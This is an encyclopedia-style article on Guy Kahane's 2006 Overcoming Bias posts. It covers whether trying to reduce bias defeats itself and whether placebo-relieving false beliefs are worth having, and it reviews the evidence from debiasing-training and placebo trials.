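# Guy Kahane's posts on the early Overcoming Bias blog

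## The blog in its first weeks and Kahane's part in it

Guy Kahane, a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote two short posts in late 2006 for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that had opened eight days before the first post. The blog was about bias, roughly a systematic tendency for beliefs to depart from the truth. The standard example is overconfidence, in which people rate their own abilities higher than their evidence warrants. Its contributors hoped to reduce bias in themselves and others, a deliberate effort that psychologists call debiasing. In *Pascalian Meditations* (28 November), Kahane asked whether trying to reduce bias defeats itself, since a biased mind has to correct itself. In *Bias, Well-Being, and the Placebo Effect* (2 December), he asked why we should want truer beliefs if they make us less happy.

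### The blog and its authors

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias. In the blog's opening statement, he claimed that natural tendencies such as overconfidence and wishful thinking distort our beliefs. Worse, he wrote, we tend to convince ourselves that we have noticed and corrected these distortions when we have not. This second claim is awkward for a blog with this name because it applies to anyone who sets out to overcome bias. Kahane's first post deals with a version of that claim.

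Hanson proposed to spend a little less effort on each specific topic and a little more on how to be less biased in general. Three days after the launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on another blog, quoted his list of subjects: common patterns of bias and self-deception, statistical tools, computing and data-gathering aids, and social institutions that might discourage bias.

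He preferred to call the site a forum. To him the word meant that the authors were mainly talking to each other and did not mind if others listened or joined in, whereas bloggers write for an audience. His explanation appears in Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*, a note on a site about prediction markets (markets in which people bet on events and whose prices serve as forecasts). According to the note, fourteen authors were planned, five of them from the prediction-market field. Anyone else who wanted to post had to send Hanson a thoughtful essay first.

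The blog was also tied to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though accounts differ on how closely. The 2006 notice described the blog as part of the Institute, and POSIWID's *Overcoming Bias* (2007), a post on a blog about how systems behave, described the Institute as the host of Overcoming Bias. The blog's own later page, Overcoming Bias' *About*, mentions several "supporting" organisations but says that none of them paid the authors to blog or necessarily endorsed their views.

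Kahane was one of the blog's Oxford contributors. His curriculum vitae (Kahane, 2017) lists two positions that began in 2006, as Deputy Director and Research Fellow at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and as Research Associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. The faculty's page, University of Oxford's *Guy Kahane*, confirms the deputy directorship and its starting year. He had completed his doctorate in 2005 under the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome. In 2006 he published an encyclopaedia entry on the ethical significance of pain, which is also the main example in his second post.

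Kahane wrote two of the 48 posts listed for 20 November to 14 December 2006 in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, an index on the old wiki of the site that later grew out of the blog. Hanson wrote 24, Hal Finney, a programmer, wrote nine, Eliezer Yudkowsky five, Peter McCluskey three and Bostrom two. Paul Gowder, Nicholas Shackel and Adrian Tschoegl wrote one each. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, had drafted *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) that August as a chapter for a book Bostrom was co-editing, so some of these people knew each other's work on bias before the blog existed.

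POSIWID objected that although the blog's stated agenda was to find remedies, and it spoke of "our" biases, its contributors tended to write about the causes of bias and about bias in other people. The early titles partly support this. Hanson wrote about why academics are liberal, why bosses prefer overconfident managers, and how the needs of a good story get in the way of good forecasting in science fiction. Kahane wrote about debiasing itself and whether it is worth attempting.

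Others on the blog had doubts too. On the day of Kahane's first post, Gowder published "(In)cautious defense of bias". According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that it takes bias to fight bias and that some biases may act as beneficial self-fulfilling prophecies. On 4 December Hanson warned that the biases we can see may be cancelling out others that we can't, so partial debiasing could leave us less accurate, but he added that nobody should use this as an excuse.

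### What the authors meant by bias

In the three days before Kahane's first post, the blog's contributors argued about what "bias" means. Hanson had remarked in passing that bias is just avoidable systematic error. Bostrom replied on 25 November in *What exactly is bias?* that "avoidable" makes the definition both too wide and too narrow.

The definition is too wide because almost any ignorance is avoidable in some sense. A woman who has never heard of overconfidence, and who rates herself above average on most things without strong evidence, could avoid her error by getting the right information. But if lacking obtainable information makes a person biased, then Socrates was biased merely because he knew no evolutionary theory or neuroscience. The definition is also too narrow because some biases may be unavoidable. If the woman learned about overconfidence but, for deep psychological reasons,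 could not shake off the illusion, Bostrom would still call her biased.

Kahane himself tentatively defined a bias as any non-rational factor that consistently pushes a person's beliefs about some subject in the same direction. On this definition, systematic error is evidence of bias but not proof, because a person can reason sensibly from a plausible but false assumption and be wrong about a whole subject. A biased belief can also be true. For example, a mechanism that evolved to impress other people may cause someone to think highly of herself, and she may happen to be as good as she thinks.

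Hanson answered the next day in *To the barricades! Against … what exactly?* A mind that existed only to reduce error, he argued, would try to minimise a weighted average of its errors, within the limits of its information, time and money. Human minds also form beliefs for other purposes, such as getting people to like and respect us, which makes our beliefs less accurate. He therefore proposed that "bias" on the blog should usually mean "cheaply avoidable error" or, where more precision was needed, "belief error especially avoidable by sacrificing other belief functions". His example was overconfidence. We think well of ourselves so that others will too. We can correct for this by remembering to be modest or by creating norms of modesty, if we accept that others will then think a little less of us. This takes less effort than studying our own abilities in detail.

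A commenter asked where "cheap" ends, and what to call an avoidable error that takes a lot of effort to avoid. The commenter also asked why the blog should not simply aim to minimise error, starting with whatever reduced it most for the effort. Hanson replied that he did not want to demand infinite effort. He granted that "Overcoming Error" would have been a cleaner name, but said it would have conveyed less about why the blog's authors expected to succeed.

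Yudkowsky gave his definition in *… What's a Bias, Again?*, also on 26 November. He thought the question came in the wrong order, because we start by wanting the truth, then find obstacles in the way, and then notice that a large group of them seem to have something in common. He suggested that these obstacles come from "the shape of our own mental machinery" rather than from the cost of information or limited computing power. He left out errors caused by false teaching, culture or damage to one person's brain, since he took biases to be common to all human beings. By this definition, Plato's ignorance of general relativity was not a bias. Plato's belief that philosophers make the best kings would be a bias if it came from a universal instinct for self-promotion, but not if his father had taught him to promote his own profession. Yudkowsky also disagreed with Hanson by saying that biases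 may not be easy to correct, and may not be correctable at all.

Bostrom's overconfident woman shows where the three definitions part. The table applies each of them to four versions of her.

| The woman who rates herself above average | Bostrom: a non-rational push on belief | Hanson: cheaply avoidable error | Yudkowsky: an obstacle from the shape of the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, and could correct herself by remembering to be modest | Bias | Bias | Bias |
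| She is wrong, knows about overconfidence, and cannot shake it off | Bias | No bias, unless social norms could cheaply correct her | Bias |
| The usual self-flattering mechanism is at work, but she happens to be right | Bias | No bias, as there is no error | Unclear: the mechanism breeds errors, but her belief is true |
| She is wrong because of a head injury | Bias | Depends on the cost of correction | No bias |

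The case of the woman who cannot shake off her illusion matters most for Kahane's first post. If a bias is by definition easy to avoid, there is little point in asking whether people can overcome their biases, because the definition already implies that they can. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's definitions leave that question open.

Kahane joined the dispute in the comments after Bostrom had begun to revise his definition of bias. A commenter called Paul had asked why bias must push beliefs in any particular direction, since someone who picks beliefs at random after a period of thought, just to look decisive, also seems biased. Bostrom's new version defined bias as a factor that systematically shapes our beliefs and whose function is neither to maximise accuracy nor to save intellectual resources. He included the condition about resources so that a person who runs out of time would not count as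 biased.

Kahane replied that this was still inadequate, because our interests and values also shape our beliefs systematically. They determine what we look into, and their function is neither accuracy nor economy. Someone who cares about birds will form many beliefs about birds and few about football, which need not involve bias as wishful thinking does. He suggested that a bias must *directly* shape belief, but admitted that "directly" was not very clear. Bostrom took the word as a placeholder for the idea that shortages of time or effort, and differences of interest, do not favor believing a claim over its opposite.

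In the same comment Kahane noted that different kinds of thing can be biased. When we call a person biased, we usually also blame her a little for how she forms her beliefs, but we do not blame a biased perceptual system or capacity for estimating probabilities. Evidence can also be biased, as when a sample is unrepresentative, even if the person relying on it has no way to know and her faculties work perfectly. Hanson's "cheaply avoidable" fits biased people much better than biased faculties or evidence, since blame makes sense only where a person could have done better.

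Another commenter in the thread, "Nick S", almost certainly Shackel, had proposed defining bias as systematically irrational belief, where a belief can be irrational because the believer ought to have looked further. Bostrom objected that this would make Bob, a hypothetical lazy thinker, biased about nearly everything. Bob makes perfect use of the evidence he has, but on many topics he would benefit from gathering more, and his opinions would change if he did. Nick S disagreed, saying that laziness makes a person inaccurate in general, while bias has to involve skewed belief on a particular topic or misuse of a particular kind of evidence.

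They did not settle how to define bias. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, which he has since revised as *What's a Bias?*, Hanson wrote that the authors mostly agreed on what they were about but that it was very hard to define, and that he would turn to concrete examples. Bostrom later posted a typology of biases on Overcoming Bias that included avoidable ignorance of important facts, which his own first definition had left out. He allowed that there might be no truth to discover here, "just a convention to be stipulated". Kahane's two posts do not depend on a settled definition, since both use "bias" in the rough sense of a systematic push away from the truth.

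### After December 2006

These two posts, both from 2006, are the only ones by Kahane located on Overcoming Bias. A third is possible, since the LessWrong index stops in mid-December 2006 and the other evidence is thin. *Great rationality posts in the OB archives*, a reader's selection that runs to 28 June 2007, includes posts by Hanson, Carl Shulman, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and others but none by Kahane, though it is not a complete list. Kahane's curriculum vitae lists about nineteen of his posts for another blog and does not mention Overcoming Bias.

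The blog did well. In late 2007 Tyler Cowen, the economist whose doubts about Hanson's truth-seeking had prompted Kahane's first post, recommended it to readers of *Foreign Policy*. He wrote in *Expert Sitings* (2007) that it offered daily tips on how to "trump the biases we all carry". A few dozen people wrote for the blog, though most posts came from Hanson and Yudkowsky, and the topics gradually changed. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, Less Wrong, and Hanson turned Overcoming Bias into his personal blog. Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him in 2012, when he wanted time to write a book. In 2013 it again became his personal blog, and he still writes there.

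Kahane did his later blogging on Practical Ethics, the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. An early author list from the Centre also includes Bostrom, Shackel and Sandberg, so he was still blogging with some of the same people. Several of his posts there return to bias and well-being. In "The Stuff Dreams Are Made Of", he discussed research which finds that dreams are more often nasty than pleasant, concluded that this "serious negative bias" makes our lives significantly worse on balance, and asked whether we should do something about it. Much later, he and four co-authors wrote *How Utilitarian Are You?*, which offers readers a nine-question scale of how far they lean towards utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends only on how good their consequences are. A scale of this kind would be one way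 to test a guess Kahane had put to his readers in "Pascalian Meditations", that people who are keen to minimise bias also tend to sympathise with consequentialism.

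## Does trying to reduce bias defeat itself?

On the blog Marginal Revolution in November 2006, Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, published the remarks that prompted "Pascalian Meditations". He did not share Hanson's desire to "preach truth-seeking" and found it somewhat quixotic. He thought Hanson believed in an Archimedean point, a standpoint outside our biased thinking from which we could be objective if only we had the will. Cowen placed himself closer to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious thinker. We should try to improve ourselves, he wrote, but we are "weak and in the dark no matter what". He thought a pragmatic, sceptical pluralism with "a healthy dose of ego to get the work done" was most likely to bring society closer to the truth, and that too strong an attachment to truth-seeking might even distract us from that pluralism.

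In his post on Overcoming Bias, Kahane found two objections in this passage. One is that a biased mind cannot correct itself. The other is that trying too hard to correct it will leave us with fewer true beliefs.

### The Augustinian Argument

Kahane had once called the first objection the Augustinian Argument, after Augustine, the early Christian theologian who held that fallen human beings cannot save themselves by their own efforts. It runs roughly as follows:

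1. Bias runs all through our thinking.
2. We can correct it only with that same thinking, because we have no other.
3. There is no Archimedean point from which to check the result.
4. So our attempts to correct bias will be biased too.
5. So these attempts defeat themselves, and we must learn to live with our bias.

Kahane granted that the argument has some force, but he thought it was hard to state without undermining it. The claims that we are biased and that our corrections will be biased are products of human thinking. If bias spoils every conclusion we reach, it spoils these two as well, and we have no reason to believe them. Anyone who makes the argument must therefore hold that we can know both claims, but not precisely enough to do anything useful with them. Kahane asked what grounds there could be for believing "this peculiar combination of propositions". He also pointed out that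 Augustine and Pascal believed divine grace offered a way out, but he doubted that we should sit and hope for a miracle to improve our beliefs.

This reply does not refute the argument if someone can supply the grounds Kahane asked for. The combination is also less peculiar than he suggests. A woman may read that most people are overconfident, accept that she probably is too, and still not know how overconfident she is or on which subjects.

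The step from "biased" to "self-defeating" is weaker, though Kahane did not attack it directly. Suppose a programmer keeps estimating that a certain kind of job will take ten days, and her records show that these jobs take fourteen. With a calendar and some arithmetic, she can correct her next estimate by multiplying it by 1.4, even if her first guesses remain just as optimistic.

Even a biased correction would help her. Suppose she reads her records too favorably and multiplies by only 1.2. She now forecasts twelve days and is wrong by two days instead of four. Any multiplier between 1 and 1.8 brings her forecast closer to fourteen days than her original guess of ten. She would end up worse off only if she corrected in the wrong direction or by more than twice the right amount.

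Her method also avoids Hanson's worry that the biases we can see may be cancelling out others that we can't. The records show the combined effect of everything that distorts her estimates, so she doesn't need to know which biases are involved. Hanson's worry applies to people who correct for a single bias without checking the results.

The example is favourable, however, because jobs finish on a definite date and the next job resembles the last. Someone with biased views about politics or her own character rarely gets such a clear answer. The programmer also has to interpret her records correctly. A September 2007 post on Econlib, an economics site, argued that guessing and then getting feedback will eventually lead to the truth unless the guesser has confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Such a person hears "you're getting colder"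 as "you're getting warmer", and further guesses may not help her. The programmer would have this problem if she blamed every late job on bad luck.

According to *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on software design, Shepperd and colleagues tried to correct real estimates of this kind. They countered developers' over-optimistic predictions by deliberately anchoring the developers on pessimistic ones. Anchoring is itself a bias, in which people's judgements stay close to a number they have just seen, so the method fits Gowder's claim that it takes bias to fight bias. It also casts doubt on the second step of the Augustinian Argument, since other people chose the anchor and the developers did not have to rely on their own thinking alone.

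### What happens when people try to correct themselves

Psychologists had studied the Augustinian predicament well before 2006. In 1994 Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what a person needs to correct a bias. As Kenyon and Beaulac summarise it in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (2014), the person must be aware of the unwanted process, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control and mental resources to adjust their response. Kahane's "peculiar combination" describes someone who is aware of the process but does not know its size or direction.

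Wilson and Brekke's survey, which the economist Bryan Caplan quoted at length on Econlib in 2010, found mixed results when experimenters warned people about something that might distort their judgement. In some studies the distortion disappeared, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. In one group of studies, experimenters put the idea of kindness into people's minds before asking them to rate a stranger. This normally makes people rate the stranger as kinder, but those who realised that the idea had come to mind for an arbitrary reason tended to rate the stranger as *less* kind than they otherwise would have.

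Caplan remarked that economists would be more inclined to see a mix of under- and over-correction as evidence that people are rational, presumably because opposite errors tend to cancel out. This cancelling would not help an individual who over-corrects. But although the people in the kindness studies overshot, their correction was self-defeating only if they ended up further from their normal rating than they would have been without it.

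Kenyon and Beaulac are more pessimistic about people correcting themselves unaided. They reviewed the evidence on what they call the intuitive approach, which is to teach students about biases and expect them to become less biased. One of their main examples is Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 work on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as inevitable once it has happened and to exaggerate how much one expected it. Fischhoff pointed out that several natural remedies did not work well, including explaining the bias and asking people to avoid it, getting them to care about accuracy, and having them diagnose the bias in others first.

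One problem is the bias blind spot. People can accept that a bias is common, and even that they are prone to it, while believing that they are not showing it now. Thinking harder may not help. Kenyon and Beaulac cite research suggesting that when a person asks herself "Am I being fair?", the bias can affect her answer too, and she then trusts the result more. The best evidence for the Augustinian Argument is that in some studies, attempts at self-correction made the bias worse.

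The most effective method in Kenyon and Beaulac's review was to consider how things might have turned out differently and what would have led to those outcomes. However, it worked mainly when an experimenter guided people through it. Kenyon and Beaulac concluded that critical thinking courses should also teach people to shape their surroundings and decision procedures so that biases do less damage.

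In April 2007, Yudkowsky gave a related warning that knowing about biases can hurt people. He recalled a man who used what he had learned about bias to reject other people's conclusions but not to question his own. After learning that experts are overconfident, the man decided not to trust them, then made a complicated and highly questionable forecast himself. Yudkowsky told him about the danger of arguing too cleverly against unwelcome evidence. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man dismissed him as a sophisticated arguer without pointing to a flaw in the argument.

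Yudkowsky also cited experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to favour arguments for their own side. This supports him only indirectly, since those people knew more about politics, not about bias. He kept teaching people about biases, but covered motivated scepticism before overconfidence. One commenter had met people who believed that every bias has an equal and opposite one and used this as an excuse to keep their original opinions. He recommended giving rough sizes for opposing biases.

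Formal training has worked better than these stories suggest. *Debiasing Decisions* reports that early attempts had little success, but it also describes two experiments that followed people over time, in which a single session with a computer game or an instructional video produced medium to large reductions in bias.

Tangen, Saeri and colleagues have since reviewed 54 randomised controlled trials of debiasing training in educational settings, with 10,941 participants. They pooled 160 results from 41 studies and found that training made people slightly less likely to commit biases, with an average difference of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students. *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about the research, describes erroneous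 thinking as reversible with training, which is too strong for an effect of this size.

Longer training may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared students in a semester-long programme with students whose philosophy classes did not include it. The trained students showed smaller biases on four of the five rules of reasoning tested. The exception was the rule concerning the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is due. On the other four, the differences exceeded 0.8 standard deviations and lasted up to 16 months. Because the study compared classes, some of the gap may come from differences between the students who took them.

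Other researchers have tested whether training carries over to new problems and to professionals. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, high school students who had learned to resist causal illusions (seeing a cause where there is none) still did better on a task with a different set-up and content. In *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested most of one European country's national risk analysts and a matched group of master's students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students before training, and a single session reduced it in both groups.

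One field experiment bears directly on the fear of over-correction. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes how participants worked on a case about whether to go ahead with a race, which was the worse choice. Those who had received debiasing training came up with fewer arguments for racing and were more likely to choose the best solution. This is a single experiment, but it measured the quality of a decision and not just whether people showed a particular bias.

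Together, the trials are strong evidence against the claim that all attempts to reduce bias defeat themselves. They are weaker evidence about a person working alone, because in each trial someone else chose the bias and designed the training. A group blog falls between the two, since its members can correct each other but may also share the same biases. In August 2007 a reader called Matthew C, commenting on Econlib, agreed with Hanson about the value of overcoming bias but said he had stopped reading the blog because it had become a lost cause for that ideal. He thought some of its contributors seemed to believe their own thinking was infallible.

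### Can people try too hard?

The second objection is that trying too hard to prevent bias will, in the long run, leave us with fewer true beliefs. Kahane recognised the pattern from debates about consequentialism. People who try to do the most good on every occasion may end up doing less good, and he noted that both critics and defenders of consequentialism accept something like this.

Defenders respond by distinguishing the standard for what makes an act right from the method a person should use to decide what to do. A consequentialist can believe that the right act is the one with the best consequences and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating the consequences each time. If people do more good by following that rule, her own standard supports the advice.

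Kahane thought that the objection could not simply carry over from consequentialism to the pursuit of less bias. Against consequentialism, he said, it relies largely on the claim that biases will lead people who aim at the most good away from that aim. For example, someone might convince herself that a theft which benefits her is best for everyone. Kahane could see only one reason why the aim of overcoming bias should act as a bias, which was that our efforts to overcome bias will themselves be biased. He thought this reason repeated the Augustinian Argument and had all the same problems.

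This is too hasty, because bias is only one reason why aiming at the good can go wrong. The moral philosopher Brad Hooker gives four reasons in *Rule Consequentialism*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2003, revised 2008). People often lack detailed information about the consequences of their acts. Getting it may not be worthwhile given what is at stake. They may also miscalculate, especially when they are biased, rushed or facing a complicated problem. Finally, people might stop trusting each other if they knew that everyone was ready to break a promise whenever doing so seemed best overall, though Hooker notes that philosophers disagree about this. His first two reasons do not depend on bias, and both have counterparts for someone trying to improve her beliefs.

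A historian with forty hours to study a question may learn less if she spends thirty of them examining her own motives and ten in the archive than if she does the reverse, even though nothing has biased her. Kahane has a partial answer. In a closing remark, he imagined someone saying that Cowen objected only to *overzealous* truth-seeking. He replied that a policy we know will harm our pursuit of truth is not a way of pursuing it, just as being sanctimonious is not part of morality. On this view, the historian should stop examining herself once she would learn more in the archive. Limited time restricts how much debiasing is worth doing, but it does not make the aim self-defeating. How much is worth doing depends on how large the biases are. In the same August 2007 discussion on Econlib, one participant argued that people who think biases in choosing causes are usually large will find it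 hard to justify giving bias a low priority.

Lost motivation is a harder case for Kahane. Cowen thought that people need some ego to get their work done. A hundred scientists might each overrate their own idea and spend years on it. Most would be wrong, but a few would make discoveries that none of them would have made if they had judged their odds accurately. Someone who wants society to know more would then have a reason to leave the scientists' overconfidence alone.

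Kahane does not address this possibility in his reply. Cowen had written about what leads *society* closer to the truth, while Kahane wrote about how many true beliefs "we" form, which blurs the difference between a person's own accuracy and what everyone eventually learns. Gowder made a similar case on the blog that same day. According to LessWrong's index, he argued that random error helps truth develop by a kind of evolution, and that we need errors to exercise our reasoning and debating skills. None of the three offered evidence on how often overconfidence helps in this way.

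Even if trying to reduce bias often defeats itself, that does not undermine the aim of finding the truth. Kahane observed that people who want to minimise bias rarely value doing so for its own sake, so they could consistently tolerate a bias that led them to more truth. They are also in an easier position than some consequentialists. According to *The role(s) of rules in consequentialist ethics*, it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules while denying that rules have any part in what makes an act right. Truth-seekers can use any rule of thumb that works, since whether a belief is true does not depend on how someone arrived at it.

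Few comments survive under the post. One commenter told the bloggers to meditate and look deeply into the mind instead of trying to work out how to fix society. A longer response discusses "the consensus that Hooker describes", almost certainly the agreement among philosophers that people should not decide what to do by calculating consequences each time. Hooker writes in his encyclopaedia entry that no serious philosopher now defends that procedure. The surviving copy doesn't name the commenters, but Kahane probably wrote the longer response, since it continues the post's argument and uses the phrase "As I said".

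Its author points out that the consensus advice to follow ordinary moral rules does not depend on how biased a particular person is. Philosophers do not tell people to start calculating once they are confident of having overcome their biases. They assume that we cannot rely on people to overcome certain ingrained biases, even people who wholeheartedly accept consequentialism. He complains that philosophers usually make this very large empirical claim sketchily and without real evidence, though he allows that plenty of supporting evidence exists. He would have expected consequentialists to take more interest in whether people might overcome these biases. The training results make that a fair challenge, but overcoming bias would not be enough to overturn the consensus, because an unbiased person would still lack information about many consequences and would need time to find it.

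### Are people who want less bias more consequentialist?

Kahane linked his guess about consequentialism to a structural similarity between the two projects, though he noted that minimising error is a far more definite goal than maximising well-being or value. None of the surviving comments discusses the guess, and nobody appears to have tested it since.

To test whether an interest in reducing bias is linked to favouring consequentialism, researchers would need to measure both attitudes in a broad sample that included people indifferent to debiasing. If 60% of the blog's readers favoured consequentialism, that figure would mean little without the percentage among otherwise similar people who had no interest in reducing bias. Readers of a blog by economists, programmers and philosophers might lean towards consequentialism because of their education or profession, or they might have come to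 the blog because they already agreed with its contributors' moral views. The researchers would therefore also need to check whether the link remained among people of similar age, education and occupation.

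## Are false beliefs worth having if they relieve pain?

Kahane's second post, *Bias, Well-Being, and the Placebo Effect*, asked whether people would be happier if they were less biased, leaving aside whether they can become so. It opens with a 1988 review by the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown of experiments on positive illusions, which are flattering or over-hopeful beliefs about oneself, one's control over events and one's future. As Kahane summarised the review, such illusions are normal and seem to promote well-being, and only depressed people are largely free of them. He suggested that if illusions do make us happier, it is hard to see why we should give them up unless true beliefs are valuable for their own sake.

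Kahane narrowed this question to one example, the placebo effect on pain. People who can get themselves to believe that something will ease their pain are likely to feel less of it. To get this relief, he wrote, they must believe, falsely and without justification, that some remedy or ritual will help. People who watch for error and bias find that hard, so they will suffer more than credulous people, which he called "profoundly unfair".

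He would have preferred not to accept this conclusion, and he considered four ways of resisting it:

1. We can now deal with pain well enough without placebos. Kahane thought this was only partly true.
2. Credulous people also suffer more from the nocebo effect, which is harm or discomfort caused by expecting it, so their gains and losses balance out. He said there was no evidence for this.
3. Careful people are good at self-deception too, and just have more sophisticated ways of convincing themselves that all will be well. He thought this was also only partly true of placebos.
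4. Credulity is a general vice. Nobody can decide to be credulous only where it helps, and the harm done by sloppy beliefs elsewhere greatly outweighs the relief from pain.

Kahane chose the last of these. LessWrong's index omits his choice and summarises the post by its starting point, "Self-deceptive illusions appear to make us happier". His choice gives us a reason not to become credulous, but it does not remove the unfairness. A careful person could be better off over her whole life and still be in more pain after an operation.

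### Are illusions good for us?

Kahane explicitly left open whether positive illusions cause well-being or merely accompany it, but his opening question depends on the answer. If people become over-hopeful because their lives are going well, losing the illusions need not make them unhappy. In 1994 the psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block examined Taylor and Brown's case and concluded that the evidence did not show that illusions foster mental health.

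The claim about depressed people rests largely on experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button and then judged how much control they had over a green light. Students who were not depressed sometimes thought they had control when they had none, while depressed students judged more accurately. In 2022 Amelia Dev and colleagues gave a similar task to 380 people and found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to illusions of control or overconfidence.

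Depressed people may even be less careful in some ways. In *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, more depressed participants were more credulous. This does not directly contradict Taylor and Brown, because credulity is different from thinking too well of oneself, but it does count against the idea that depressed people generally see the world more clearly.

### How much do placebos relieve pain?

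A commenter whom Kahane addressed as Glen doubted that there was much of a placebo effect, because people often seek treatment when they feel worst and would have improved anyway, and a patient who is asked how she feels may say "a little better" just to be nice. Glen cited *Is the Placebo Powerless?* (Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2001), which found little evidence in general that placebos had powerful clinical effects. Kahane replied that he had restricted his claim to pain, where he thought the scientific consensus was very strong. He added that many brain-imaging studies had shown placebos affecting areas associated with pain, such as the anterior cingulate cortex.

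Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche's results for pain give Kahane modest support. They pooled trials that randomly assigned some patients to a placebo and others to no treatment. Most earlier reports measured only how much patients improved after taking a placebo, so they counted people who would have recovered without it. In 27 pain trials with 1,602 patients, those who received a placebo reported less pain than untreated patients by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 9.6).

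Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche could not rule out Glen's suspicion that patients were being polite. Patients knew whether they had received any treatment, and placebos had no significant effect on objective outcomes. A later Cochrane Collaboration review covered 234 trials and, according to *Placebos in clinical care*, again found only small and inconsistent effects on outcomes that patients report themselves, such as pain and nausea.

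The effect varies a lot around the average. A passage from the Cochrane review, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Why I don't believe in the placebo effect*, gives 10 points on the 100-point scale as the smallest effect that matters to patients. The average effect in 2001 was smaller than this, but in four German acupuncture trials, sham treatment reduced pain by 16 points, about three-quarters of the effect of anti-inflammatory drugs on arthritis pain.

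Laboratory studies also find that the effect depends on the type of placebo. In *Placebo effects on cutaneous pain and itch*, a meta-analysis of experiments on skin pain, the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations for inert creams and gels and 0.67 for sham electrical devices. There is less research on patients. *Placebo effects in low back pain* found only four studies that compared pain after a placebo with pain after no treatment, and three of them favoured the placebo. *A meta-analysis of pain intensity changes after placebo interventions in facial pain* reports a 30% drop in pain after a placebo, but that figure includes any improvement that would have happened anyway.

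Kahane's argument from brain imaging has held up less well. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) ran the largest single imaging experiment on placebo pain relief, reported in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*. They put the same cream on two patches of skin and told participants that the cream on one patch was an effective painkiller called "Prodicaine" and the cream on the other had no effect. They then secretly applied less heat to the "Prodicaine" patch, so that the painkiller seemed to work. Finally, they scanned 392 people while applying equally intense stimuli to both patches.

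Participants reported less pain from heat on the "Prodicaine" patch (an effect of 0.53 standard deviations) and less from pressure (0.34), although the researchers had used only heat to build trust in the cream. Yet the cream did not change a pattern of brain activity that closely tracks pain signals from the body. For heat, the data favoured no effect on this pattern by odds of 23 to 1. The cream reduced activity in another pattern, linked to how people evaluate pain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues note that emotion, language and movement affect activity in part of the cingulate cortex, so a change there does not show that pain signals have weakened. An earlier analysis of 603 people, *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, found small, widespread reductions in pain-related activity, but it left open whether these came from weaker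 pain signals or from emotion and decision-making.

It may not matter for Kahane's argument whether a belief weakens pain signals or makes a person mind the pain less. A person who minds her pain less suffers less, even if the signals from her hand are as strong as before. Kahane later worked on this distinction with Farias and Shackel. Their paper *The Scientific Study of Belief and Pain Modulation* distinguishes beliefs that reduce pain from beliefs that help people endure it, and the unpleasantness of pain from the anxiety that often comes with it. Imaging studies cannot settle the argument about fairness until we decide which of these counts.

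### Does the relief need a false belief?

Kahane's premise that people must believe *falsely* that a remedy will make them feel better does not fit well with his account of the placebo effect. Suppose a woman's headache eases because she believes a sugar pill will ease it. She was right that the pill would help, though she was wrong about why if she thought it contained a drug, and she may have been wrong about how much. If she expected her pain to fall by 20 points and it fell by 6.5, she expected about three times the relief she got, but she still got some.

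A commenter similarly suggested being more tolerant of optimism, in moderation, but not of credulity. A hopeful estimate of one's chances might be unrealistic if one ignored the effects of hope, but fairly accurate once one included them. This works only where hope improves the outcome enough to make the estimate accurate. If a patient is optimistic about a scan she had yesterday, her optimism may ease her pain, but it will not change the result.

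Another commenter pointed out that patients in double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor staff know who is getting the real treatment, know they might be getting a placebo, yet still seem to benefit. He suspected that the effect was more than half as large as it would be if patients felt sure they were getting a proven treatment, and proposed comparing trials in which patients had different chances of receiving a placebo. He concluded that rationalists should sign up for more blinded trials instead of trying to convince themselves that homeopathy works. His point also applies to the 2001 figures, because 112 of the 114 trials that Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche analysed had a third group that received an active treatment, so many patients on placebo presumably knew they might not be getting it. Patients who were fully convinced may therefore get more relief than the 6.5-point average,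 but some relief seems to be available without full conviction.

Researchers have since gone further and given people placebos openly. Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants, all of whom knew when they were taking a placebo. Most trials used pills, and others used nasal sprays, creams or even decaffeinated coffee. Their main results, in standard deviations, were:

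| Group of results | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Patients | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Mostly healthy people | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Outcomes people reported themselves | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

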